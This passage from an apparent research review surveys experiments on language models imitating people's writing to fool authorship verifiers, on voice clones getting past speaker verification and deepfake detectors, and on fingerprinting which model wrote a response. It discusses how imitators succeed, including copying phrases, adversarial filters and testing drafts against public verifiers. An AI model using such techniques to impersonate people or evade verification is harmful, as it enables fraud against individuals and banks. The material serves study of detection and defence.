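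They also measured partial copying, as the share of three-word sequences that two sentences have in common. One customer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". The two sentences share five of their ten distinct three-word sequences, for a score of 0.5. The average of each person's highest score was about 0.9 for Gemini and 0.33 for people's own reviews. The other five models all scored below 0.33, so they reused the customers' phrases less than the customers themselves did. This fits Zeng and Nini's finding that GPT-4o repeats too little.

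Copying can defeat a distance measure because copied sentences contain the target's real punctuation, rhythm and choice of small words. The distance only reflects how close the new text is to the sample, so copying scores well even though a copier can only rearrange old sentences, not write new ones as the person would. Gupta and Ishihara compared each imitation with the same three reviews that the model had seen, which favours copying. Comparing it with the person's other three reviews would have been a harder test.

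An examiner can catch this kind of imitation by searching the known texts for matching sentences, and Gupta and Ishihara recommend doing this alongside any similarity score. But the search only works if the examiner has the texts that the imitator copied. An imitator with access to a victim's private messages may have material that the examiner has never seen.

The success rates determine how much evidence an acceptance provides. Gupta and Ishihara chose people whose genuine reviews were all within the threshold of one another, so the verifier would accept every genuine pair. An acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 40 (1/0.025) if the only alternative author is Claude Opus, and about 3 if it is Gemini.

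People with a consistent style were easier to imitate. The correlation was strongest for Gemini (0.66) and statistically significant for every model except DeepSeek. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. Part of the correlation with consistency is probably geometric, because no new text can be close to all three of a person's reviews if those reviews are far apart. But a consistent style also makes a person easier to verify, so the people for whom verification works best may be the most vulnerable to imitation. The experiment used only the 100 most consistent writers, so imitation would probably succeed less often for ordinary customers.

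Gupta and Ishihara also trained a classifier to identify which of the six models, or a human, had written a review. It was right about 87% of the time using only counts of words and word pairs. Some of that accuracy may come from superficial differences. "I've", "it's" and "don't" each appear more than once in the list of most useful words, probably because some sources used straight apostrophes and others curly ones. This difference does help identify the source, but an imitator could remove it in seconds.

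### What the 78% success rate measured

*Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 78% for impersonation and 92% for obfuscation with small models that anyone can download.

Alperin and colleagues attacked one verifier, a neural network called BigBird, whose training data included other texts by the same writers. For impersonation, they used fan fiction cut to about 250 words per text and chose five target writers. They began with pairs of texts by different people that BigBird had correctly rejected, then had a model rewrite one text in the style of the other's writer. An attack succeeded if BigBird now accepted the pair. They had between one and eight stories by each target, but they don't report using BigBird's scores to improve the imitations.

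The 78% success rate was the maximum, which a model called Mistral reached against one author using one sample story. Against another author, also with one story, it succeeded 11% of the time. Averaged over the authors, the success rate was 50% with Mistral and 55% with its larger relative Mixtral. More material didn't reliably help, since three stories worked better than all the available ones for four of the five authors.

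The 92% figure is for a different task, disguising authorship, and different material, celebrities' tweets. On fan fiction, the highest success rate for disguise was 83%. BigBird still worked after light rewriting and began to fail only when the attackers had paraphrased about half of the text. Disguise is usually easier than imitation, because a disguised text can differ from its author's style in any way, whereas an imitation has to resemble one particular person's style.

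Alperin and colleagues succeeded where Zeng and Nini failed, but not because they used a stronger model. Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, is much weaker than GPT-4o. Alperin and colleagues did use a more elaborate method than a single request, first extracting a description of the target's style and then applying it, but Zeng and Nini's multi-step prompts did no better than their simple one.

The choice of verifier probably matters more. BigBird compared only about 250 words on each side. Zeng and Nini gave their verifiers much more text, such as 2,000 tokens of known writing and 500 of disputed writing in the Twitter test. Their verifiers also gave very different results on the same imitations. STAR firmly rejected imitations on which AdHominem was inconclusive. One network's vulnerability is therefore weak evidence about the others, and Zeng and Nini's results are equally weak evidence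 about BigBird.

The two studies also measured different things. Alperin and colleagues counted verdicts that changed from "different authors" to "same author". Zeng and Nini reported average likelihood ratios and the relative change in rejection rates, which can look reassuring even if a minority of imitations succeed. Running the same imitations through both sets of verifiers and counting acceptances at the same false rejection rate would settle much of the disagreement.

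Copying is another possible factor. Alperin and colleagues checked whether each rewrite preserved the original text's meaning by measuring its overlap with that text, but those measures don't measure how much wording the rewrite took from the target's stories. Given Gemini's results, a high success rate is ambiguous without a check for such copying.

### More determined imitators

All of these machine imitators relied on prompting, except one in *Masks and Mimicry*. An imitator could also fine-tune a model, training it further on the target's writing so that the style becomes part of its weights. Gupta and Ishihara cite earlier research in which this improved personalised writing, but they tested prompting because they expect most wrongdoers to prefer cheap and simple methods. Zeng and Nini also left fine-tuning to future work.

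Alperin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small and now very old model, on each target's four to eight stories. Its success rate ranged from 11% to 77%, depending on the target, so it did not clearly beat prompting. It also damaged the text, in one example turning a man's sigh of relief into a muddled sentence about a woman who had expected more. BigBird might accept such a passage, but a person reading it would probably notice the problem. The result is little evidence of what a current model could do after training on years of somebody's emails, the case that should worry a forensic examiner most.

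An imitator could also test drafts against a verifier and keep the ones that score best. Zeng and Nini name this as an important gap in their experiments, as do Gupta and Ishihara. The concern is realistic because some verifiers, including LUAR, are publicly available. Until someone measures how well this method works, the low success rates apply only to imitators who make one attempt without knowing how the verifier will respond.

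Each of these experiments judged one imitation at a time, and a longer deception may be harder to sustain. In *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) point out that small regularities add up when an investigator combines many texts from one account. They cite a Reddit experiment in which software placed the true author among its top eight candidates 2% of the time from one comment, but 93% of the time from sixteen. Those comments were neither disguises nor imitations. But if an imitator makes the same small mistakes in every message, those could add up too, and a verifier might be confident after reading fifty emails even if it was unsure after one.

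### Fooling readers

A text that fails to fool software may still fool a person. Jamie Starbuck's emails deceived his wife's relatives, although forensic linguists later noticed that he used semicolons, which she favoured, in a different grammatical role than she did. Neither Zeng and Nini nor Gupta and Ishihara showed their imitations to readers, but both warn that people may accept texts that verifiers reject. They cite earlier studies in which readers failed to detect imitations of particular people, including public figures such as politicians.

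Public figures are a special case because a model may have learned their style from large amounts of published text. Gupta and Ishihara also cite research showing that people struggle to tell machine-written text from human writing, which is a different task from judging whether a particular person wrote something. A woman might believe that a person wrote an email and still doubt that her sister did. However, a relative expecting news may pay more attention to what an email says than to its punctuation, so an imitator who knows the right names and plans may not need to match the style closely.

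Crude imitation can also satisfy software while looking wrong to a reader. In *Masks and Mimicry*, one of Mistral's rewrites that appeared successful turned a plain sentence about a character knocked down by another's wings into an outburst beginning "Holy crap". Software that compares style can't determine whether the supposed author would say such a thing in that situation. Readers who know the author might be able to tell, but they have to be suspicious to report it, and a verifier can only reject an email that someone has thought to check.

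## Experiments in recognising a speaker's voice and mannerisms

Software imitates a person's voice much better than it imitates their writing. Speaker verifiers rarely confuse two people speaking in their own voices, but they often accept a cloned voice, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. So they need a second program to detect synthetic speech. On one large public test of these detectors, the best error rate fell from 2.59% in 2024 to 0.14% in November 2026. But detectors that did well on this test have done much worse on recordings from other sources.

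### From a recording to a decision

A speaker verifier works much like the style embeddings used for text, except that its neural network converts recordings into vectors. When a customer enrols, the system stores the vector of their voice. On a later call, it computes a new vector and accepts the caller if the cosine similarity between the two is above a threshold.

In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) tested a verifier of this kind on genuine recordings and found an EER of 5%. Their verifier also adjusted each score for the recording's similarity to other speakers' voices, which serves the same purpose as the decoys in the impostors method. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) reports an EER of 2.25% for a combination of several networks on a different collection.

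Voices are distinctive partly because of anatomy. The length and shape of the vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips, affect which frequencies it amplifies, and the size of the vocal folds limits the range of pitch. Rhythm, pauses, pronunciation and phrasing are mostly habits, which people can change and mimics can copy. A network trained to recognise speakers learns whatever features separate the speakers in its training data, without labels showing which come from anatomy and which from habit.

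Cloning systems can copy a person's voice without copying their mannerisms. Text-to-speech systems read typed text aloud in the target's voice. Voice conversion systems change the voice in a recording of another speaker, so the result can combine the target's timbre with the other speaker's timing and phrasing. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), a study of cloned voice actors, had to allow for such traces of the other speaker in all its converted recordings.

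### What clones do to a verifier

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that three voice-cloning systems all got past a leading verifier at high rates, even though the verifier's false acceptance rate on genuine speech was 0.01%, which is NIST's limit. The average similarity between a clone and its target was above 0.55 for every attack, close to the 0.6 to 0.8 typical of two genuine recordings of the same person.

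If a voice verifier accepts nearly every genuine customer but only about 1 in 10,000 strangers speaking normally, an acceptance favours the genuine customer over such a stranger by a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. The ratio is only about 2 when the alternative is a voice clone that passes half the time.

The attackers in that test used 10 to 30 minutes of each target's speech, an amount many people have posted online. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in a fuller evaluation also called *ASVspoof 5*, note that current cloning technology can work from just a few seconds of speech.

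### The ASVspoof 5 challenge

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in detecting fake speech. The fifth edition used audiobook readings by almost 2,000 people, who recorded themselves on their own equipment. The main test contained 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes. The training data included none of the test's speakers and none of the 16 attacks that produced its fakes. Seven of these attacks passed the cloned speech through a filter optimised to mislead a detector, a speaker verifier or both.

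The organisers' two baseline detectors had done well in earlier editions of the challenge, but this time their equal error rates were 29% and 36%. The lowest rate was 8.61% among entrants who could train only on the challenge's own recordings, and 2.59% among those who could also use networks pre-trained on large amounts of other speech.

Older cloning technology was sometimes harder to detect than newer technology. For entrants limited to the challenge's data, the hardest attack to detect was MaryTTS, an old method that joins snippets of the target's recorded speech, much as Gemini reused sentences from people's reviews. MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks to detect with systems built on pre-trained networks.

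The detector with the 2.59% EER also shows how much depends on the threshold. The organisers had set the threshold at about −0.64, assuming that scores would be log likelihood ratios. This detector's scores all lay between 0 and 1, so it accepted every fake. A bank that used the detector with such a threshold would have had no protection, despite the low EER. Wang, Delgado and colleagues later showed that a simple mathematical conversion of the scores largely fixed the problem.

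A second track tested complete systems, which had to reject both clones and other people's genuine voices. The organisers scored them by a weighted cost:

cost = 1.58 × share of genuine target recordings rejected + 0.16 × share of other people's recordings accepted + 0.84 × share of fakes accepted

The weights reflect an assumed mix of calls in which fakes are about five times as common as other impostors. A system that accepts everyone has a weighted error of 1. The organisers' verifier, without a useful detector, had a weighted error of 0.69 even at its best threshold, so it was only moderately better than no check. The best entry that used pre-trained networks had a weighted error of 0.08.

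### Unfamiliar attacks and recordings

ASVspoof 5 kept the test attacks out of the training data, but the genuine recordings in the training and test sets came from the same audiobook collection. To test detectors on less familiar data, Wang, Delgado and colleagues asked the top five teams that had used outside data to run their detectors on other collections, and four agreed. Each collection supplied 3,000 genuine recordings and 3,000 fakes.

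| Test recordings | Lowest EER of the four | Highest EER of the four |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone task | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake task | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from online video | 6.9% | 14.7% |

Better cloning can't explain this pattern, because the 2015 fakes are older and cruder than those in ASVspoof 5. The detectors had apparently learned the quirks of specific recordings and cloning methods, not a general difference between human and synthetic speech. Wang, Delgado and colleagues also trained one detector on several combinations of datasets. Some combinations helped, but none gave acceptable error rates on all 14 test collections.

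The WildSpoof Challenge, which followed ASVspoof 5, moved away from clean, controlled recordings. Some entrants built systems that clone voices from everyday recordings, while others built verifiers to resist clones (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan*). The combination of networks with the 2.25% EER was part of one entry. That entry's detector had an EER of 0.16% on test recordings from the collection it was trained on. The complete system's cost, on the same kind of scale as above, was 0.04 on those recordings and 0.40 on ASVspoof 5.

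Results also vary widely between attacks. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall EER of 3.60% on ASVspoof 5, but the rate was 0.48% for the voice-cloning system XTTS and 7.74% for another, YourTTS. Anyone can download either system, so an attacker could choose the more effective one.

The 0.14% figure comes from *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a vendor's report on its own detector. The detector caught at least 99.9% of fakes from 15 of the 16 attacks, including those with adversarial filters. The challenge entrants had to follow rules about training data, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, the test that the 2024 baselines failed is now nearly solved. Given the declines in the table, a near-perfect score on ASVspoof 5 is still weak evidence of how well a detector will handle a cloning system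 or a kind of recording that is new to it.

### Listeners

On most phone calls, only the listener checks who is speaking. In January 2024, before the New Hampshire primary, tens of thousands of voters received a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested listeners on voices cloned with the commercial service used for that call. The study cloned the voices of 220 people from two short recordings each.

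In the first experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices might be artificial. The median listener answered "same person" for 100% of pairs of genuine recordings by one speaker, 83% of pairs that matched a speaker with their clone, and 11% of pairs by two different people with similar voices. If these medians are treated as rates, a listener is about 9 times as likely to answer "same person" for two genuine recordings of one speaker as for recordings of two similar-sounding people, but only 1.2 times as likely as for a speaker and their clone.

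In the second experiment, another 300 listeners heard single recordings and knew that some were artificial. They correctly identified 61% of clones and 67% of genuine voices, where guessing would give 50%. They did better with longer recordings and with unscripted speech, perhaps because spontaneous answers contain more of the rhythm and hesitation that clones reproduce poorly. The recordings averaged about five seconds, much shorter than the 40-second Biden call.

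The listeners didn't know any of the speakers, so the 83% may overstate how often clones fool close relatives. A daughter might notice that a clone pauses where her father wouldn't. But a real caller could also make the clone more convincing with a plausible story and a sense of urgency, which the recordings lacked.

Other experiments suggest that people are unlikely to learn to hear the difference quickly. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners were biased towards calling clones human, and that some clones seemed more real than the voices they copied. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial voices but did not make their answers more accurate.

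### A politician's mannerisms

Video also shows how a speaker's facial expressions and head movements go together, and these combinations are fairly distinctive. For example, one politician might usually lower their head while frowning, and another might keep it still. In *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019) used such combinations to build what they call a "soft biometric" model of a particular person.

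Researchers collected videos of Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren. Software tracked movements such as raised brows, wrinkled noses, dropped jaws and pressed lips, according to Neuroscience News. For each politician, the researchers then modelled how these expressions and head movements correlate. A correlation is close to 1 if two movements rise and fall together and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A new video fails the check if its correlations don't fit the politician's usual pattern. The method told real videos from fake ones with 92% to 96% accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers develop “soft biometrics” from facial expressions to detect deepfakes*.

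The researchers considered three kinds of fake, which break the pattern in different ways:

- In a face swap, software puts the politician's face on an impersonator's head. The face is right, but the impersonator's expressions and movements remain.
- In a puppet-master fake, an impersonator's movements drive an image of the politician.
- In a lip-sync fake, software changes only the mouth in a genuine video, so the mouth no longer moves in step with the rest of the face.

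After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelenskyy surrendering. In response, *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (Boháček and Farid, 2022) described a model trained on more than eight hours of authentic video from four settings. The model used gestures as well as face and head movements, and the journal version also included vocal mannerisms. It could distinguish Zelenskyy from deepfake impostors.

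Boháček and Farid acknowledge that this approach needs hours of video, which makes it practical for world leaders but not for most people. Mannerisms also depend partly on the occasion. A president may be more formal in an address than in an unscripted interview, so a model trained on one setting could reject a genuine video from another. During a war, wrongly dismissing a real message from the president could be as harmful as believing a fake one.

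The method works because forgers copy a person's face but neglect their mannerisms. The check uses no secret information, so a generator trained on the same hours of public video could learn the mannerisms too, including which movements go together. The fakes behind the 2019 and 2022 results had an impersonator's movements or a mismatched mouth, so the results don't show how well the models would detect fakes from a generator trained to reproduce the person's mannerisms. A politician with many hours of video online is the easiest target for that kind of forgery, although the same footage makes the politician easiest to protect from a face swap.

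### Voice checks in banking

By autumn 2026, banks were reconsidering voice as proof of identity. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) describes fraud in which the caller sounds like a familiar customer and types at an ordinary pace, so typing rhythm may not help as a second check. According to McConvey's *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (2026), suppliers including Pindrop, Netarx and Onecom have begun to monitor whole conversations instead of checking identity once at the start. These trade reports describe the industry's concerns and products, but they don't show how often a cloned voice gets past a particular bank.

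Losses from impersonation can be large even when no voice check is involved. McConvey reports in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* that fraudsters used AI impersonation to steal €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram. Because this was a messaging fraud, it provides little evidence of how well automatic voice checks work. Regulation offers banks limited guidance. Jakimenko (2026) argues in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* that the EU's AI Act is seriously lacking in rules on identity verification.

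Clones are probably rare among ordinary calls to a call centre, so even a good detector could give staff more false alarms than real clones to check. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 calls in a million use a clone. At an EER of 0.14%, a detector would catch 999 of the clones and wrongly flag about 1,400 genuine customers. At an EER of 10%, which is typical of the 2024 detectors on unfamiliar recordings, it would catch 900 clones and wrongly flag almost 100,000 genuine customers.

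### Phone lines, noise and persistent attackers

Telephone systems discard part of the sound, including some of the evidence a detector needs. ASVspoof 5 simulated this with various compression methods and modelled phone connections. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* reports an equal error rate (EER) between 2.88% and 3.49% for ten kinds of compression and 4.48% for the simulated calls. The choice of cloning system affected the EER more than the phone connection did.

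The 2024 entrants had the most trouble with newer compression methods that use neural networks to rebuild the sound. These methods can leave the same traces in genuine speech that cloning systems leave in fake speech, so a detector that relies on those traces may reject an honest caller whose phone service uses such compression. Noise-removal software could have a similar effect.

The speech was also unusually tidy, because people reading audiobooks speak steadily and rarely interrupt themselves, unlike a worried customer calling from a busy street. It was all in English, and Wang, Delgado and colleagues note that detectors trained on English may do worse in other languages.

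ASVspoof 5 included attackers who could adapt to a limited extent. Contributors tuned their cloning systems against stand-in verifiers and detectors, and the adversarial filters made even the least effective attack more dangerous. But the contributors had no access to the entrants' detectors and couldn't change their attacks after seeing which fakes failed. A fraudster who can call a bank repeatedly may learn which clones get through, unless the bank limits attempts.

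## Experiments in naming a language model from its answers

Software can usually identify the language model behind an answer if the model is on its list of candidates. One classifier picks the right model out of five 97% of the time from a full response. A newer method picks the right model out of 94 with 92.5% accuracy, using forty one-word answers. Results are much worse when the true model is missing from the list, or when the list contains the same model under several settings.

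### Where a model's habits come from

When someone asks a model to name a colour, the probability of each answer depends on how the developer built the model. Bruckner describes several layers, starting with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and determines whether a possible answer is one token or several. The training text makes some answers more common than others. Post-training, in which developers tune the model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, shifts the probabilities again. So does quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. Two developers are unlikely to make the same choices at every stage, so the most probable colours differ between their models.

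These preferences persist even when the task calls for randomness. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked models for random sequences of two symbols and examined the probabilities the models assigned to each symbol. For most pairs, one symbol was more than twice as likely as the other over three-quarters of the time, so the sequence depended more on the model than on the random draw.

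Most models share many favourite answers, though. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), 105 models answered 96 questions such as "Name a tree". When asked for any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 28 of the questions, one answer made up at least 80% of replies. Such common answers do little to identify a model, so the useful evidence comes from unusual ones. Parikh's *Forty Questions* (2026) gives the example of a model that repeatedly answers "petrichor" where most others answer "lavender".

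### Reading whole responses

The simplest approach treats each model as an author. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) reports that counts of short sequences of characters, words or parts of speech could distinguish text written by humans, ChatGPT and Llama about as well as neural networks.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a neural network on 10,000 responses from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. The network identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. To find out which features mattered, they removed parts of the text and trained a new classifier on what was left.

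| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full response | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, such as headings, bold text and lists | 73.1% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |

Most of the signal is in word choice. A much simpler classifier that only counted words and word pairs was right 85.5% of the time. ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", for example, while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". The first token of a response was enough for about 50% accuracy.

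The signal also survived some rewriting. Sun and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the responses, and again trained new classifiers, this time on the rewritten text. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising. Models therefore differ in what they mention and how much detail they give, as well as in their wording. But an examiner who doesn't know how a text was rewritten has no such training set, and the experiment doesn't show how well the original classifier would do on rewritten text.

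The signal is weaker if the model only edits a person's writing, probably because the person has already supplied the content and much of the wording. *Beyond Via* (2026) tested academic abstracts that models had polished. Classifiers could tell two models apart 80% to 90% of the time, but accuracy was only about 60% with four classes.

Closely related models are also harder to separate. Accuracy was 59.8% among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%. Changing only how tokens were drawn from the same model made almost no detectable difference. However, the classifiers were still accurate on unfamiliar prompts. One that Sun and colleagues trained on four smaller models' answers to one collection of prompts scored between 89.9% and 98.9% on three other collections.

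### Eight crafted questions

A tester who can query a service can choose questions that bring out differences between models. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) looked for questions that different models would answer differently but that the same model would answer consistently under different system prompts. They started with about 50 candidates, searched for a combination that worked well together, and ended up with eight.

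Some of the questions are about the model itself, and the answers are often false. Qwen2-7B answered that it was connected with Google's DeepMind, and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly gave its name as Phi. A model's stated name is therefore a poor way to identify it, but a false answer can be as useful as a true one if the model gives it consistently. Other questions prompt refusals, whose wording varies between models, or mix several languages to see which one the model answers in.

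A neural network converts each of eight question-answer pairs into a vector, combines the vectors and picks one of 42 model versions. It was right 95.3% of the time, and about 90% of the time with only three questions. None of the system prompts in the test had appeared in the training data. Accuracy was lowest, at about 85%, for Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which the network often confused with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of that model.

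Fixed questions can be much less accurate at identifying a model when a service gives it elaborate system prompts. Li and colleagues tested 27 candidate models under 18 system prompts, and their comparison baseline identified the model correctly only about 48% of the time. A long system prompt can influence the answer more than the question does, and a medical assistant may refuse an odd question about code.

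The paper's own method, which reached 80.6%, starts by asking the service ordinary questions about its subject. It then compares the service with each candidate model in three ways: it gives the candidates the same questions, has them continue the service's answers, and asks follow-up questions. The service's answers give the candidates some of the context that the hidden instructions created. In a preliminary test with four models, each model generally assigned the highest probability to its own responses.

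### Comparing tallies of one-word answers

One-word answers are cheap to collect and need no trained network to interpret. Bruckner's method uses ten tasks, such as naming a random animal, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. This makes 40 questions, each of which most models answered 30 times. For each question, the distance between two models is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let *P* and *Q* be the two models' answer distributions, and let *M* be their average:

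JSD(*P*, *Q*) = H(*M*) − ½H(*P*) − ½H(*Q*)

Here H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answers are:

H(*P*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Suppose one model always answers 42 and another answers 42 half the time and 37 the other half. The first distribution has an entropy of 0 and the second an entropy of 1. The average of the two distributions gives 42 a probability of 0.75 and 37 a probability of 0.25, so its entropy is 0.81. The divergence is that entropy minus the average of the two models' entropies, 0.81 − 0.5, or 0.31.

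With all 40 questions, this method had the 7.3% EER and 0.971 AUC described earlier. The EER was 23.3% with one question and 10.6% with eight, so most of the improvement came from the first eight questions. Collecting over 326,000 answers from 165 models cost $34.44, or about 21 cents per model.

When the reference answers came from one hosting company and the test answers from another, the AUC fell to 0.880. Part of that drop may come from how the pairs were labeled. The calculation counts two companies' versions of a model as the same model if they share a name, but Bruckner suspects that in some of the most different pairs, the companies aren't running the model in the same form.

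The method also excludes models that always reason before they answer, including some flagship models. Their final word follows a hidden or visible chain of reasoning, so it isn't a direct draw from the probabilities Bruckner wanted to measure.

### Adding up the evidence from each answer

Parikh's method asks which model was most likely to have given the answers. It uses the 96 questions from the census and 94 of its models. Each model's profile records how often it gave each answer in earlier samples. To score a new set of answers against model *m*, the program adds up

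log [ (*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*) ]

over all the answers. For each one, *n* is the number of times model *m* gave that answer to that question, *N* is the number of samples in its profile for the question, and *V* is the number of different answers across all models, plus one. The model with the highest total wins.

The 0.1, known as a pseudocount, prevents a single unexpected answer from ruling out the true model. Without it, any answer missing from a model's profile would have a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

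An unusual answer that one model gives occasionally can be much stronger evidence than an answer both models give almost every time. Suppose model A answered "petrichor" in 6 of 8 samples and model B never did. The denominators cancel because they are the same for both models, so another "petrichor" is (6 + 0.1)/(0 + 0.1) = 61 times as likely under A. If A had given the answer only once, the ratio would still be 11. If A answered "lavender" in all 8 samples and B in 7, the ratio for another "lavender" would be only 8.1/7.1, or 1.14.

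The size of the pseudocount determines how heavily the program relies on rare answers. Increasing it to 1 reduces the 61 to 7, and Parikh found that this lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Reducing it to 0.01 did not change accuracy.

| Number of questions | Accuracy with one answer each | Accuracy with two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% |
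| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% |

Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. The remaining errors with 96 questions were all between models in the same family.

Parikh also tried Jensen–Shannon distance on 66 of the questions. With forty answers, it identified the right model 65% of the time, compared with 92% for the likelihood method and 76% for counting matches with each model's most common answers. The distance measure was at a disadvantage because one answer per question is too few to estimate a distribution. The comparison therefore shows that likelihoods make better use of small samples, but it doesn't cover larger ones such as Bruckner's, which typically had 15 answers per question on each side.

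The totals shouldn't be read as calibrated likelihood ratios, because adding the logarithms treats each answer as independent evidence, and Parikh notes that many of the questions carry similar information. LambdaG's raw totals overstate the evidence about human authors for much the same reason. The overstatement matters less for choosing the best candidate than for telling a court how strong the match is.

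### Changes of prompt, host and date

System prompts make models harder to identify. Parikh tested 14 models with no system prompt, with "You are a helpful assistant" and with a short instruction to be a friendly assistant called Ava. All the profiles came from answers given without a system prompt. The generic instruction lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and the Ava persona lowered it by 9 to 16. Asking more questions made up for some of the loss. With 31 questions asked four times each, accuracy was still 94% with the generic instruction and 91% with the Ava persona. But both prompts were a single sentence, and a real service may have pages of instructions.

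To test the program on another host, DeepInfra, Parikh queried ten models there under random code names and recorded the program's guesses before looking at the key. The program named all ten correctly with the full set of questions and eight with the best twenty questions. Ten models are a small sample, and some of the reference answers may also have come from DeepInfra. In a later audit, the method matched 92 of 96 commercial endpoints to their advertised models.

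There is less evidence about change over time. The 14 models' favourite answers matched those from earlier runs on 89% of the questions. Two halves of the same day's answers matched on 84%, though each half contained fewer samples, so the difference between dates was no larger than ordinary sampling variation. Parikh describes the gap between runs as weeks to three months, but according to the listed collection dates, sampling for six of the 14 models began less than a week before the repeat. The runs were too close together to show much about whether a fingerprint would last a year.

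A model's reasoning setting can also affect how it is identified. The program attributed answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to its predecessor, Kimi K2, when reasoning was turned off. A tester who had profiled a model only at its default setting could mistake a change of settings for a change of model.

### Models missing from the list

A program only has to rank the candidates to name a model from a list. To recognise that a model is not on the list, it must also decide how close a match has to be, usually without examples of the models it will need to reject. Unlisted models often resemble a listed one. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the candidates, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. Parikh's method likewise assigns a new model to its nearest relative, and Parikh did not test a way of rejecting such matches.

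Pasquini and colleagues had more success with an additional classifier that judged whether a service's answers were close enough to a known model's. It was right about 82% of the time. They also showed that a tester can add a new model to the database without retraining the neural network. Accuracy on models added this way was 81%, compared with 91% for models the network had trained on.

The task is harder still if the tester wants to identify a model's settings. Richardeau and colleagues designed *FLIPS* for regulators who want to check that a service still behaves as it did during an audit. They treated a model with a particular temperature, system prompt or level of quantization as a separate instance, and created 237 instances from 25 open models. Their program prompts an instance for random sequences of two symbols and calculates 57 statistics, such as how often the sequence switches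 from one symbol to the other. A classifier then uses these statistics to identify the instance.

The ICML conference abstract of *FLIPS* reported accuracies of 96% when all instances were on the list and 90% when some were not. Those figures came from a data error. Some statistics can't be calculated for certain sequences, and the code filled each gap with that instance's average, using the same value in the training and test data. The classifier could therefore recognise an instance by its filler value. Correcting the error reduced the original method's accuracy with eight queries from 96.2% to 24.6%.

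After correcting the error and redesigning the method, Richardeau and colleagues reached 60% with eight queries and 77% with 32. A version of LLMmap they adapted to the task reached at most 33%, partly because Pasquini and colleagues designed LLMmap to ignore the settings that *FLIPS* is meant to detect.

The corrected method is poor at recognising unlisted instances. When Richardeau and colleagues withheld 10% of the instances from the list, the program flagged 41% of the withheld ones as unknown, and only 23% of its flags were correct. The main difficulty was near-duplicates. In 91% of cases, the listed instance that best matched a withheld one differed from it in only one respect, such as the system prompt. When every withheld instance differed from the listed ones in at least two respects, the AUC for recognising unknown instances rose from 0.69 to 0.85.

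### Answers at the edge of a model's knowledge

Factual questions can also distinguish models if they are hard enough. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use questions with numerical answers to look for facts at the edge of what a model knows. Most models know the height of a famous mountain, so the answer doesn't separate them. If the mountain is very obscure, a model may give a different figure each time it is asked. The useful questions fall between these extremes, where one model keeps giving the same answer and others give different ones. The answer doesn't have to be correct, as long as the model repeats it.

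Fang and colleagues tested how often each of four models repeated its own recorded answers and how often other models gave the same answers. On questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, the model repeated its answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time. On common facts, other models matched 78% to 96% of the answers. On the most obscure questions, a model repeated only 39% to 45% of its own answers.

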